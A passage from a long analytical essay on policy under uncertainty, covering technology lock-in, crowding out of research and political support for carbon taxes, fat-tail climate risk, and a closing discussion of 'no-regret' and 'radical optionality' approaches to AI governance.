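Supporters of clean-energy research can reply that most of these dangers come from buying equipment. Researchers can improve a technology before it has customers, giving a lagging design a chance to catch up. If the work fails, no utility has to keep an unwanted plant running to recover its cost. A subsidy for buyers tends to go to whatever is already on sale, which adds to its lead.

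The reply is right about a programme that supports several designs at an early stage, but not about one that funds only a single design. In the invented market, research that added 6 to the value of A for everyone would make A worth 16 to a type S customer, compared with 15 for B. Every customer would then choose A from the start, even if the government bought none. If the research added 6 to both technologies, the choice between them would be as open as before. Helping only A is a mistake if B would have gained more from the same work, and the government can't find that out without funding some research on B.

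The light-water reactor is an example of such lock-in. The Navy chose the design for submarines in a programme that was largely research and development, and the civilian industry later adopted it.

Research that includes large demonstration plants can also constrain later choices. The plants that turned coal into liquid fuel had owners, contractors and workers who all had reason to want more such plants. A demonstration also gives its suppliers experience that their rivals lack, as an early sale does. The risk is greatest for technologies that need a shared network, such as hydrogen pipelines, because a second design can't easily operate alongside the first.

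### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to fund several designs. Arthur suggested that a government could pay for work on promising but less popular technologies. A budget that looks best on average won't necessarily do this. In Marangoni and colleagues' model, for example, 80% of the research money went to batteries. A government worried about lock-in may have to reserve some money for rival designs within each field, and accept that it will give some of them too little money to learn much.

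A ministry also has to decide when to drop a design, and a good design can fail its early trials. Suppose the better of two designs has a 40% chance of failing each trial. If the ministry drops any design that fails its first two trials, it will drop the better one 16% of the time. If it waits for a third straight failure, the chance falls to about 6%, but it also spends more on designs that should be dropped.

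End dates suit subsidies for buyers because they stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent, but they don't prevent lock-in if the subsidy affects the market quickly. In the invented market, three early purchases were enough to decide the outcome, so even a one-year subsidy could last too long. Limiting how much of the subsidy any one design can receive would protect better against lock-in.

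An early end date can harm slow measures. A builder won't train a workforce for a renovation programme that may close in three years. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte therefore recommend announcing long-term goals together with binding short-term ones. Their example is the European limits on carbon dioxide from new cars, which were 130 grams per kilometre for 2015 and 95 for 2020. They also warn against defining such policies too narrowly, because officials may know less than companies about which technology will work, and narrow rules encourage lobbying. A limit on emissions per kilometre lets carmakers choose how to meet it.

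Review points let a government change course while keeping its long-term goal. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte recommend updating targets when a measure turns out to cost more or to cut emissions less than expected. The best time for a review is shortly before the next hard-to-reverse expense, when waiting for information has the most option value. At the German site, that would be before 2040, when the company has to decide whether to pay for a hydrogen connection. By then it would know whether the network exists and what the fuel costs, and its boilers could still run on gas if it decided not to connect.

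## Can a cheap measure crowd out a better one?

A measure that locks nothing in can still be a poor choice if it takes the place of something better. Economists call it *crowding out* when a measure displaces other spending, research or political support. A clean-energy research programme could hire scientists who would otherwise have done more useful work, or pay for projects that companies would have funded themselves. It could also persuade voters that the government has dealt with climate change, so that they lose interest in a carbon tax.

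Each kind of displacement would leave different evidence. If energy research takes scientists from other fields, other research should shrink as energy research grows, and scientists' pay should rise faster than their numbers. If public money replaces private money, companies that receive grants should spend less of their own money on research than similar companies without grants. An effect on political support is harder to show, because researchers have to compare people who know about the cheap measure with similar people who don't, and ideally find out how they later vote.

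### Scientists and research budgets

It takes years to train a battery chemist, so a government that suddenly doubles its battery research will mostly hire people who are already working on something else. The cost depends on how much other research stops and what it was worth. If a share *d* of the new energy research replaces other research, and each pound of that other research was worth *v* pounds to society, then:

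cost to society of each pound of energy research = 1 − d + d × v

In the invented country, research was worth funding above a 12.5% chance of a large problem. That threshold rises in proportion to the cost.

| Share of the research that replaces other research | Other research worth £1 per pound | Worth £3 | Worth £4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Half | 12.5% | 25% | 31% |
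| All | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

The bottom right-hand figure uses Marangoni and colleagues' assumption that each dollar of energy research costs society four dollars. Climate modellers disagree about what share of energy research displaces other research. William Nordhaus assumed a fixed supply of researchers, so that energy research fully displaced other research, and found that energy research did little to improve climate policy. Another team assumed that the two kinds of research grow together and found a larger benefit.

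Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, first looked for crowding out in company-funded research in 16 American industries from 1983 to 1997. In industries that did little energy research, such as food and textiles, research spending did not fall when energy research rose elsewhere in the economy, so energy research did not seem to take money from unrelated industries.

In industries that did more energy research, such as oil refining and transport equipment, total research spending rose by less than energy research did. Companies might have cut other projects, but the data are too crude to be sure. Popp and Newell knew how much companies spent on energy research across the whole economy, but not how much each industry spent on it each year. If four industries share an extra dollar of energy research equally, each one's total should rise by only 25 cents even if nobody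 cuts anything.

They therefore looked within companies, using patents from 1970 to 1999 as a stand-in for research. Among 31 large companies working on alternative energy, each extra energy patent went with about one fewer patent of other kinds, though this estimate was statistically significant in only some versions of the calculation. These companies also tended to patent more after their sales rose, which suggests that they were short of research money and had to choose between projects. The 13 companies working on car technology showed no clear displacement, but that sample is small.

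The 31 companies held only 11% of the alternative-energy patents. Most of the other patent holders were small, and nearly two thirds of all holders had just one such patent. In a later summary, Popp says displacement within a company isn't a concern for these specialists, because they have no other research to cut. They might still hire scientists away from other companies, which this method wouldn't detect.

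### Was the displaced research worth less?

Popp and Newell sorted the patents of 12 oil refiners into seven fields. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of these patents, oil refining tended to make up a smaller share, as did well drilling from 1973 to 1987. Popp and Newell conclude that any displacement was probably good for the environment, because it reduced research into producing fossil fuels.

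That conclusion needs some care because the shares must add up to 100%, so when one rises, others must fall. Also, two thirds of the refiners' "alternative energy" patents in the company comparison were for turning coal into gas or liquid fuel, and moving research from oil to coal does not clearly help the climate.

Popp and Newell also measured how useful each patent was to later inventors by counting how often other patents cited it. Alternative-energy patents were 15% more likely to be cited than the same companies' other patents. But among the refiners, alternative-energy patents were only 7% more likely to be cited than refining patents, and that difference could easily be due to chance. There is little sign, then, that the displaced work was less useful to later inventors, though it may have been worse for the climate.

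The speed of a budget increase probably matters as much as its size. Popp cites a 1998 study in which the economist Austan Goolsbee found that scientists and engineers earn more in the short run when government research spending rises, because their numbers can't grow quickly. Part of a sudden increase therefore pays for higher salaries instead of more research. Popp recommends steady, gradual increases, which give students a reason to train for the field.

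### Public money and private money

Companies can also respond to public research by doing less of their own. Rossetti, who works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Effects of the Tax Reform on Energy and Environmental Research* (2021) that this is a serious risk in the United States. In 2018 American companies spent $31.2 billion of their own money on energy and environmental research, against $4.2 billion of public money, so even a small percentage cut by companies could cancel out a large percentage increase in public funding.

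Between 2011 and 2017, companies' spending on this research rose by only 7%, while their spending on all research rose by 42%. Rossetti suggests this may be because companies found better opportunities elsewhere, or because subsidies and mandates for mature energy technologies discouraged them from developing new ones.

Public research is unlikely to explain much of the difference. If companies' energy and environmental research had grown as fast as their other research, they would have spent about $9 billion more on it in 2017. Public spending on energy research was only about $1.3 billion higher that year than in 2011, so it could account for about a seventh of the gap even if every added public dollar had replaced a private one. In 2018, public and private spending both rose.

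Popp and Newell's industry data give a rough direct estimate. In each of the five industries that did the most energy research, an extra dollar of federal money for research in industry was associated with about four cents less company research the next year, or roughly 20 cents across the five. The estimate covers federal research for all purposes, including defence, so the effect of energy research could be larger or smaller.

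Displacement is more likely when the government pays for work that is already close to market. A company developing a slightly better wind turbine expects to profit from it and can use public money in place of its own. Few companies would fund a reactor design that might take 30 years to work. Rossetti cites a warning from OECD research that public funding is more likely to displace business research once it covers more than 25% of the cost. By that standard, the department's later rule that companies pay at least half the cost of some demonstrations might not be strict enough. However, public funding would displace less private spending if no company was willing to go ahead alone.

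### Would people choose the easy policy?

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a painless climate policy reduces support for a painful one. The painful policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The painless one was a *nudge*, a change that steers people without restricting their choices. Households would receive renewable electricity unless they opted out.

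The researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up one policy to get the other. The table shows how many chose the tax, with or without the nudge.

| Experiment | Tax alone on offer | Tax and nudge on offer |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, 401 people | 72% | 63% |
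| Repeat with a description that stressed the tax's cost, 399 people | 46% | 38% |
| Second test with the cost stressed, 402 people | 45% | 26% |
| The same, but with a nudge about retirement saving, 400 people | 44% | 44% |

The declines in the second and third rows were not statistically significant on their own, but every test with the green nudge showed a decline. The retirement nudge made no difference. This suggests that people saw the green nudge as a substitute for the tax and weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

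The researchers also asked 641 graduates of a public policy school about the two policies, one after the other. Support for the carbon tax was about 17 percentage points lower among those who considered the nudge first. More than half of the graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In a similar test with the general public, considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

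Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gives people false hope that they can solve the problem without paying much. Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although it would cut emissions far less. The last experiment tested this explanation. When people considered the nudge first, 60% then supported the tax. If the researchers also told them the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%. Telling them the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes raised it to 73%. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the nudge.

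### Later studies

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), which Loewenstein wrote with Nick Chater, extends the argument to behavioural policy in general, claiming that a focus on individual behaviour has drawn attention and support away from changes to the system in which people live. Later evidence is less worrying.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with more than 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. Some participants rated mostly or only lifestyle changes, while others rated government policies such as taxes and regulations. Both groups then supported government climate policy about equally. This isn't an exact replication, because participants rated lists of measures rather than deciding whether to adopt a tax when an easier policy was also available.

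Ghasemi's team also followed almost 2,800 Australians between 2021 and 2024. According to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026), people who did more about climate change in their own lives were more likely to support climate policies. But when someone started doing more, their support for policy did not change the following year. Personal action and policy support probably both reflect values that people already held.

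Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also point to small average effects. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* covers 22 experimental studies of what people do after adopting one green habit. The average effect on policy support was −0.01 standard deviations, or practically zero. By comparison, the nudge reduced support for the carbon tax by about 0.3 standard deviations in Hagmann and his colleagues' pooled climate experiments. *More green than gray?*, a later analysis of 38 studies, found strong evidence that one green habit has, on average, no effect on other behaviour.

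An average of zero can hide effects in both directions. Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires and how to fix it* (2025) reports that people who were taught only which lifestyle changes cut emissions most became less willing to vote or demonstrate for climate action. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports a similar effect on support for national policy in the agricultural sector. By contrast, three American surveys described in Institute for PR's *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?* found that reminding people of their past green actions increased support for a carbon tax on companies but did not change support for one on individuals.

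The results probably differ partly because the studies test different things. Recycling a bottle doesn't seem to change what most people think about a carbon tax. Offering people an easy policy alongside the tax, as a possible substitute, is more likely to reduce support for the tax. Research funding could have the same effect if a government presents it as the alternative to taxing carbon.

None of these studies tested research budgets, but some evidence exists for other technologies. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, describes a similar worry about *geoengineering*, the deliberate manipulation of the climate to limit the harm from warming. Scientists fear that people who hear about it will be less willing to cut emissions. Telling people that geoengineering can't solve climate change alone reduces or removes the effect,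 much as accurate information did for the nudge.

### From survey answers to laws

A 15-point drop in a survey doesn't mean that a law is 15 points less likely to pass. The participants' choices were hypothetical, so they wouldn't have to pay the tax. About 70% of those in the first experiment supported it, yet few governments have managed to pass an effective carbon tax, so answers like these overstate support for a real one.

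The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the second experiment, describing the tax's effect on household costs reduced support by 26 points when the nudge wasn't on offer, while adding the nudge reduced support by only about 8 points. Opponents of a real tax would certainly talk about household costs, and their campaign might affect support far more than discussion of a nudge would.

Legislators pay attention to public opinion, so the effect could still matter in a close vote. They may also prefer an easy policy for their own reasons, since announcing a research programme lets them claim progress without raising anyone's bills. An experiment on the public can't measure that temptation. A stronger test would compare similar legislatures before and after some of them adopted an easy climate policy, to see which later passed strict ones. Even then, the legislatures that chose the easy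 policy might already have been less willing to pass a strict one.

### Why research alone is a costly way to cut emissions

Crowding out would matter less if research could achieve the same emissions cuts as a carbon price at similar cost. Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, compared six policies for cutting emissions from American electricity generation. A price on emissions was the cheapest way to reach a given cut, and a subsidy for renewable-energy research was the most expensive.

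*What's the best way to promote green power?*, a *Resources* magazine article that seems to describe an earlier version of the same model, gives figures for the same fairly modest cut in emissions.

| Policy used alone | Cost compared with an emissions price |
|---|---|
| Emissions price | 1 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity, or a tax on fossil-fuel power | Between 1 and 2 |
| Minimum share of renewable electricity | About 2 |
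| Subsidy for producing renewable electricity | 2.5 |
| Subsidy for renewable-energy research | 12 |

The model's equation for fossil-fuel companies helps to explain why. In simplified form, a company uses more of a fuel until:

P = c + τ × m

Here P is the price of electricity, c is the cost of generating one more unit from that fuel, m is the carbon dioxide that the unit emits, and τ is the price of emissions. A higher emissions price immediately makes coal less attractive than gas, which emits less. A research subsidy is not in the equation, so it can affect these companies only later, if research makes renewable electricity cheap enough to lower P.

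In the hypothetical country, electricity from fossil fuels costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and clean electricity costs 9. Suppose the fossil fuel is coal, which emits a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and that gas would cost 6.5 cents and emit half as much. An emissions price of $20 a tonne adds 2 cents to coal and 1 cent to gas. Gas is now cheaper, at 7.5 cents against 8, so power companies can halve their emissions by switching to it. Households also have a reason to use less electricity.

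Without an emissions price, companies keep burning coal until research brings clean electricity below 6 cents, a fall of a third. With the price, clean electricity has to fall below 7.5 cents, or by a sixth. The larger fall is twice the smaller one but requires more than twice the knowledge. On the kind of curve that Marangoni and colleagues used, with a learning rate of 0.2 and no minimum cost, the smaller fall requires about 2.5 times as much knowledge as the country has now, and the larger one 7.6 times as much.

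Research alone therefore means giving up cheap emissions cuts today and paying for very large improvements later. But an emissions price alone isn't the best policy either. Polluters don't pay for the damage they cause, and inventors don't receive the full benefit of their discoveries. A column in Grist describes the standard economic view that these two market failures require two policies. In Fischer and Newell's model, the best combination of an emissions price and support for research and early production is significantly cheaper than any single policy, and it allows a lower emissions price.

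Their ranking applies to moderate emissions cuts over the near to medium term and to gradual improvements in existing technology. They say research policy probably matters more for breakthroughs that could allow much deeper cuts, but they did not model such breakthroughs. The factor of 12 also applies to the cost of relying on research alone, so it doesn't show whether a small research budget is worth having as a hedge.

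Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues take a longer view in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology. The dirty technology starts ahead, so working on it is more profitable, and its lead grows. If clean and dirty inputs can replace each other easily enough, temporary taxes on dirty production and research are sufficient, because scientists keep working on clean technology without further help once it has caught up. The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, which avoids relying too heavily on the tax.

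The two papers differ about how long a carbon price is needed, but neither supports replacing it with research. The result about temporary taxes depends on how easily clean energy can replace fossil fuels, and wind power that needs a backup on calm days is not a perfect replacement. In the model, scientists can also change fields freely, which is hard to reconcile with Goolsbee's evidence that the number of scientists grows slowly.

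### Does cheap technology make strict policy easier?

Supporters of research can argue that if voters reject carbon taxes because they are expensive, research that lowers the cost of clean energy should make the taxes easier to pass, not crowd them out. In the hypothetical country, clean electricity at 9 cents a kilowatt-hour can compete with gas only if emissions are taxed at $50 a tonne. If research lowers the price to 7.5 cents, a tax of $20 is enough. For a household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year and used to pay 6 cents for each, the annual bill would then rise by $45 instead of $90.

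Hagmann's experiments offer indirect evidence for this view. Stressing the cost of the tax greatly reduced support for it, while explaining how the revenue could offset other taxes increased support. People who object to the price of a policy should therefore object less if the price falls. But this is an inference, because the researchers varied how they described the tax, not what clean energy cost.

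Refrigerators are a better example because they involve actual regulations. Gallaher and colleagues found that public research helped American officials decide how strict efficiency standards could be. Officials are reluctant to require a refrigerator that nobody knows how to build at a reasonable price. Research can therefore help strict policy, at least where experts set technical standards. The same may not be true of a carbon tax, which is more visible to voters and has more organised opponents.

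Cheaper technology could also weaken voters' support for strict policy, because they may decide that the market will solve the problem. The nudge seemed to encourage the same false hope. Fischer and Newell describe a related difficulty. A government may promise a high future carbon price to encourage companies to invest in research, but if the research succeeds, it may no longer want such a high price. Companies that expect this will invest less. A government that pays for some of the research directly does not have to rely entirely on that promise.

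There is only weak evidence that research budgets either reduce or increase support for strict policy. The effect may depend on how a government presents the research. Raimi advises telling people how much a small measure can achieve and describing it as a step towards the same goal as larger policies. A government following this advice would announce a research budget together with a carbon price or an emissions standard, and acknowledge that the research will cut few emissions in its first years.

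### What would the money and attention have done otherwise?

The invented country shows roughly how much political displacement a research programme can cause before it does more harm than good. Suppose the chance of a large problem is 20%, and a government that waits will certainly start the full programme if the problem proves large. Waiting then costs 60 on average, while doing research first costs 57 if later action remains just as certain. Each percentage point by which research lowers the chance of later action adds 0.24 to its average cost. If research lowers that chance by more than 12.5 points, the government would do better to skip the research.

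If the government would have had only a 50% chance of acting without the research, the research can lower that chance by about 21 percentage points before it becomes the worse choice. If the government would never have acted, the research has no later action to displace and still prevents some damage.

Whether a research budget is a good idea can depend on how close a parliament is to passing a carbon tax. If the tax is two votes short, a minister who offers wavering members a research programme instead may lose the tax. But if members have rejected the tax three times and nobody plans to propose it again, the programme does little to reduce its chances of passing and may make a later tax less expensive.

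The same question applies to the scientists. A government gives up little that matters for the climate if it hires engineers who would otherwise have improved oil wells, but hiring researchers away from a vaccine laboratory could do more harm than the energy research does good. Before approving the budget, a ministry should find out where the new staff would probably come from and whether increasing spending more slowly would leave time to train more scientists.

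## When is a cheap hedge not enough?

A research programme may be far too small for the problem even if it locks nothing in and displaces nothing. In the invented country, research alone only reduces the damage from a large problem from 400 to 340. Whether a government should commit much more money now depends mainly on how bad the worst futures are and how much it could still do about them later.

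### When damage grows faster than the problem

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014) that uncertainty is a reason for more concern about climate change, although opponents of climate policy often cite it as a reason to hold back. Their argument assumes that damage is *convex*, meaning that each extra degree of warming does more damage than the one before.

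Suppose the average estimate of warming is 3°C and damage equals the square of the warming, in arbitrary units. If warming is certain to be 3°C, damage is 9. If it is equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C, damage will be either 1 or 25, which averages 13. The average is higher because 5°C of warming does 16 more damage than 3°C, while 1°C does only 8 less.

| Possible warming | Average damage if proportional to warming | If it grows with the square | If it grows with the cube |
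|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C for certain | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 2°C or 4°C, equally likely | 3 | 10 | 36 |
| 1°C or 5°C, equally likely | 3 | 13 | 63 |

With squared damage, the general rule is:

average damage = (average warming)² + variance of warming

Higher average damage doesn't always make a hedge more valuable. Suppose a measure lowers warming by half a degree, however severe the warming is. If damage equals the square of warming, the measure reduces average damage by 2.75 in both the first and last rows of the table, so it removes none of the extra damage that uncertainty adds.

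Cutting emissions, by contrast, prevents more warming if the climate is more sensitive. A cut that removes a sixth of the warming reduces damage by 2.75 if warming would otherwise be 3°C for certain, and by about 4 on average if it is equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C. So Lewandowsky's conclusion does apply to emissions cuts, at least over the range of warming where damage keeps accelerating. That range is limited because people can't lose more than everything they have.

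### Extreme outcomes

The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have little data on very large amounts of warming, so they also have to estimate how wrong their estimates might be. Weitzman showed that this added uncertainty can produce a *fat tail*, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme.

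Weitzman combined the fat tail with a standard assumption in economics, that an extra pound is worth more to someone who is poorer. In simplified symbols, the value today of one extra unit of consumption in the future is:

value = β × E[C^(−η)]

Here C is future consumption as a share of today's, E is the average over possible futures, β discounts the future, and η measures how quickly an extra pound gains value as people become poorer. If η is 2, a pound is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost nine tenths of their consumption. The table below uses invented probabilities and leaves out β.

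| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra pound | Chance with a fat tail | Adds to the average | Chance with a thin tail | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| A hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| A thousandth | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

The total settles at about 1.1 with the thin tail. With the fat tail, each rarer disaster adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit and people should be willing to give up almost everything today to be safer later. Weitzman called this the *dismal theorem* and didn't take the infinite answer literally. Capping the possible loss makes the answer finite, but its size then depends largely on the cap chosen. Weitzman's practical point was that a cost-benefit analysis that omits the worst outcomes may miss most of what matters.

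William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Taken literally, it implies that society should spend nearly all its income to reduce even a tiny chance of extinction, such as from an asteroid strike. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require governments to keep failing to respond as the evidence grew. That argument is reassuring only if the evidence arrives while governments can still act.

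Pindyck objected to the other half of the argument in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also published in 2011, arguing that it makes little sense for the value of an extra pound to rise without limit. Capping that value at 10,000 in the table reduces the fat-tail total from infinity to about 12. Pindyck showed that with such a limit, a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. A fat tail is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a strict climate policy.

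A society could also face several catastrophes, such as a pandemic, nuclear terrorism and severe warming. Ian Martin and Pindyck considered this case in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves less money for the others, so it can be right not to prevent some of them, even if each would be worth preventing by itself. I think this is the most useful of the objections for a finance ministry, which will hear similar arguments from several departments.

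### When to commit now

A large possible loss is not enough to justify an expensive commitment now if the government could do nearly as well by waiting. That is why the break-even probability for starting the full programme now was as high as 78% in the invented country. The table shows how this probability changes with the circumstances, with costs in billions of pounds. The middle column includes the £5 billion spent on research.

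| Circumstances | Total cost of waiting if the problem is large | Start the full programme now if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 225 | 78% |
| More permanent damage during the wait | 300 | 47% |
| Late programme comes too late to help | 345 | 38% |
| Too late to help, and damage from a large problem is ten times as great | 3,405 | 4% |
| More permanent damage, but £10 billion of preparation now makes the late programme faster | 215 | 84% |

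Permanent damage and long lead times both lower the threshold, because waiting then does more harm. If a large problem would also do ten times as much damage, a 5% chance is enough to justify the full programme. However, experts are unlikely to agree on whether the chance is 2% or 5%.

The last row is the most favourable to cheap hedges. The damage is still permanent, but modest spending on preparation makes it possible to act quickly later, so there is almost no case for committing now. Preparation might mean training builders, approving designs or buying land. Before funding the whole programme, a ministry should therefore find out whether preparation would let it act quickly later. Some measures would still be too slow. In Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte's example, renovating enough buildings took 45 years, and no amount of planning would have reduced that to ten.

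*Carbon dioxide as a risky asset* (Adam Bauer, Cristian Proistosescu and Gernot Wagner, 2024) suggests that climate change meets the conditions for strong action now. Its model treats emissions as a financial risk. Investors will accept a low average return from an asset that pays out when their other investments fail, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though it loses them money on average. Emissions cuts are similar if they bring the largest benefits in futures where climate damage has made people poor.

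In the model, a decision-maker chooses how far to cut emissions at several dates and learns more about the damage along the way. Many climate models use a single number for both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike unequal consumption over time. This model uses separate numbers, so it can give risk more weight without also discounting the future more heavily. Bauer and colleagues found that the risk of high damage in the distant future justifies steep cuts soon, even though the decision-maker can wait and learn. The result supported strict limits on warming under a variety of assumptions.

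One weakness in the comparison with insurance is that economic growth tends to produce emissions, so the warmest futures could also be rich ones. Emissions cuts would then bring the largest benefits when people needed them least, and a cautious investor would value the cuts less.

### No-regret actions on AI

People who work on AI policy face a similar choice, and some of them describe it in the same terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has tried to favour policies that would help however soon very powerful AI arrives. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, listed four:

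- outside organisations that can test and measure AI systems
- better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- stronger security at the leading AI companies.

Clark called these four actions "no regret" because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But Clark was increasingly worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and said the actions would "almost certainly not" be enough if it did.

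Clark's examples of what might then be necessary were all things that people could regret if powerful AI turned out to be further away.

| Action | How it helps if powerful AI is close | What is lost if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Makes hacking and insider theft harder | Work becomes slow and unpleasant, and companies may later abandon the precautions |
| Compulsory outside testing before release | Makes a voluntary precaution universal | Development slows, and a political backlash may follow |
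| Publicising specific misuses of AI | Gets policymakers' attention | People may ignore later warnings |

Publicising a misuse could also inspire someone to try it, regardless of when powerful AI arrives. The other losses in the last column are partly political, because the backlash against a failed precaution makes the next one harder to introduce. Acting too early can therefore reduce the chance of acting at the right time. Clark thought the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, previewed this backlash.

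The four "no regret" actions aren't all cheap. Chip factories and power stations cost billions, and their owners could lose money if demand for AI fell. Building them could also bring powerful AI closer, leaving less time for the testing and monitoring on the same list. Clark counts an action as "no regret" if it is useful in every future, which is close to Ranger and colleagues' loose definition. UKCIP's stricter definition also requires the benefits to exceed the costs.

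Clark had earlier put more trust in modest measures. A retrospective quoted in *gpt2 five years on* recommends pursuing a few ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" rather than betting confidently on one future. It also warns that governments seldom give back powers once they have them.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* questions whether most people should take sides between early and late arrival of human-level AI. It notes that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the time until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 in the space of five years. Anyone who accepts that timing is this uncertain has to compare the cost of each action they might regret with the chance that it will be needed, rather than ruling out all such actions or simply adopting them.

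### Four premises for radical optionality

A strategy published a year later is meant to avoid the choice by preparing for both cases. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and quickly build the ability to regulate it well later. They base their argument on four premises.

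The paper assumes that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years. It doesn't defend this premise and refers readers to debates elsewhere. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) allows about 15 years and says that even a small chance is enough for the argument to work.

Some people want to wait before writing detailed rules for AI, mainly because nobody knows what it will be able to do, how it could help or harm people, or which policies would work best. SB 1047, for example, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's limit would have taken a new law.

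**AI is a powerful technology with both civilian and military uses, so it will need some government oversight.** This argument is a response to libertarians who would leave AI to the market. The analogy is with nuclear weapons, which almost nobody thinks private individuals should be free to buy.

**Building the capacity to govern it will take years.** Governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. If they start only when the danger is obvious, they may finish too late.

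The fourth premise makes this an argument for preparation, like the £10 billion that the invented country spent early, which made late action much faster. They recommend measures that fit this description: requiring AI companies to publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to a government agency, protecting whistleblowers, expanding government testing, setting voluntary security standards, and making it easier to hire technical experts. The burden on companies could be very light. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

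Someone could accept all four premises and still want binding rules now, because legislation is slow too. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count, so a government that waits for clear evidence may not get a law in time. They answer that early rules tend to be wrong and hard to change. This claim about how governments behave needs its own evidence, since new agencies can be hard to change as well.

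### Spending almost without limit

The word "radical" refers to the budget. In the 20 April 2026 version of their essay, Winter and Bullock call for putting "almost unlimited" money, effort and political capital into keeping a government's options open. They argue that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost of a measure a thousand times over, even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money.

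The essay's wording may have softened since the April version, which describes governments "not at all concerned" with the financial cost of promising measures. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes this phrase as "not much concerned" and quotes the essay as recommending "an extraordinary amount" of spending.

In either version, this argument differs from the one for a cheap hedge. The council's wider pipe is sensible because the council loses only £100,000 if the rain never comes. Winter and Bullock argue that their spending is sensible however much the government loses, because it could gain so much more. They accept that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled. A government that had spent almost without limit would then regret most of that spending.

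The figures show how much depends on the stakes. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working.

| Gain if it works | Average gain | Average gain per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.5 |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | 1 |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 50 |
| $20 trillion | $1 trillion | 1,000 |

To be worth a thousand times its cost, the measure has to gain $20 trillion if it works, about a sixth of the world's annual output. A measure that prevented a catastrophe might be worth that much, but not every measure with "some positive impact" can be, since that impact might be as small as an improved government form.

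The whole AI transition could be worth far more than $20 trillion, but the value of any single measure depends on how much it improves the odds of a good outcome. If a good outcome is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, a $1 billion programme breaks even by raising the chance of the good outcome by one in 100,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so supporters and sceptics can't settle whether the programme achieves it. Weitzman's argument had a similar problem, because its conclusion depended on outcomes about which there was almost no evidence.

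Most of the policies on their list don't need this argument. Clark also quotes them as saying that the policies cost little compared with the possible benefits, which is an ordinary low-regret argument. It doesn't justify unlimited spending, but it is enough to justify a reporting rule that takes a few emails to follow, or a larger testing budget for the American government, which gives its AI testing body about a tenth of the funding that Britain gives its own.

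### Could the argument justify anything?

Winter and Bullock's probabilities of 95% and 5% leave out the possibility that a measure makes things worse. Suppose a measure has a 5% chance of gaining $1 trillion and a 6% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. Even if it costs nothing, it loses $10 billion on average. When the stakes are this high, a small mistake about whether the measure helps or harms matters far more than its price.

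They accept part of this point. They warn governments about counterproductive measures, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government might use them to entrench itself. Their example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they think the government appears to be abusing powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They think the measures they recommend are much harder to abuse. Clark agrees with all of their recommendations but is less confident that the measures are so much harder to abuse, because a determined government can often use a power more forcefully than its authors imagined.

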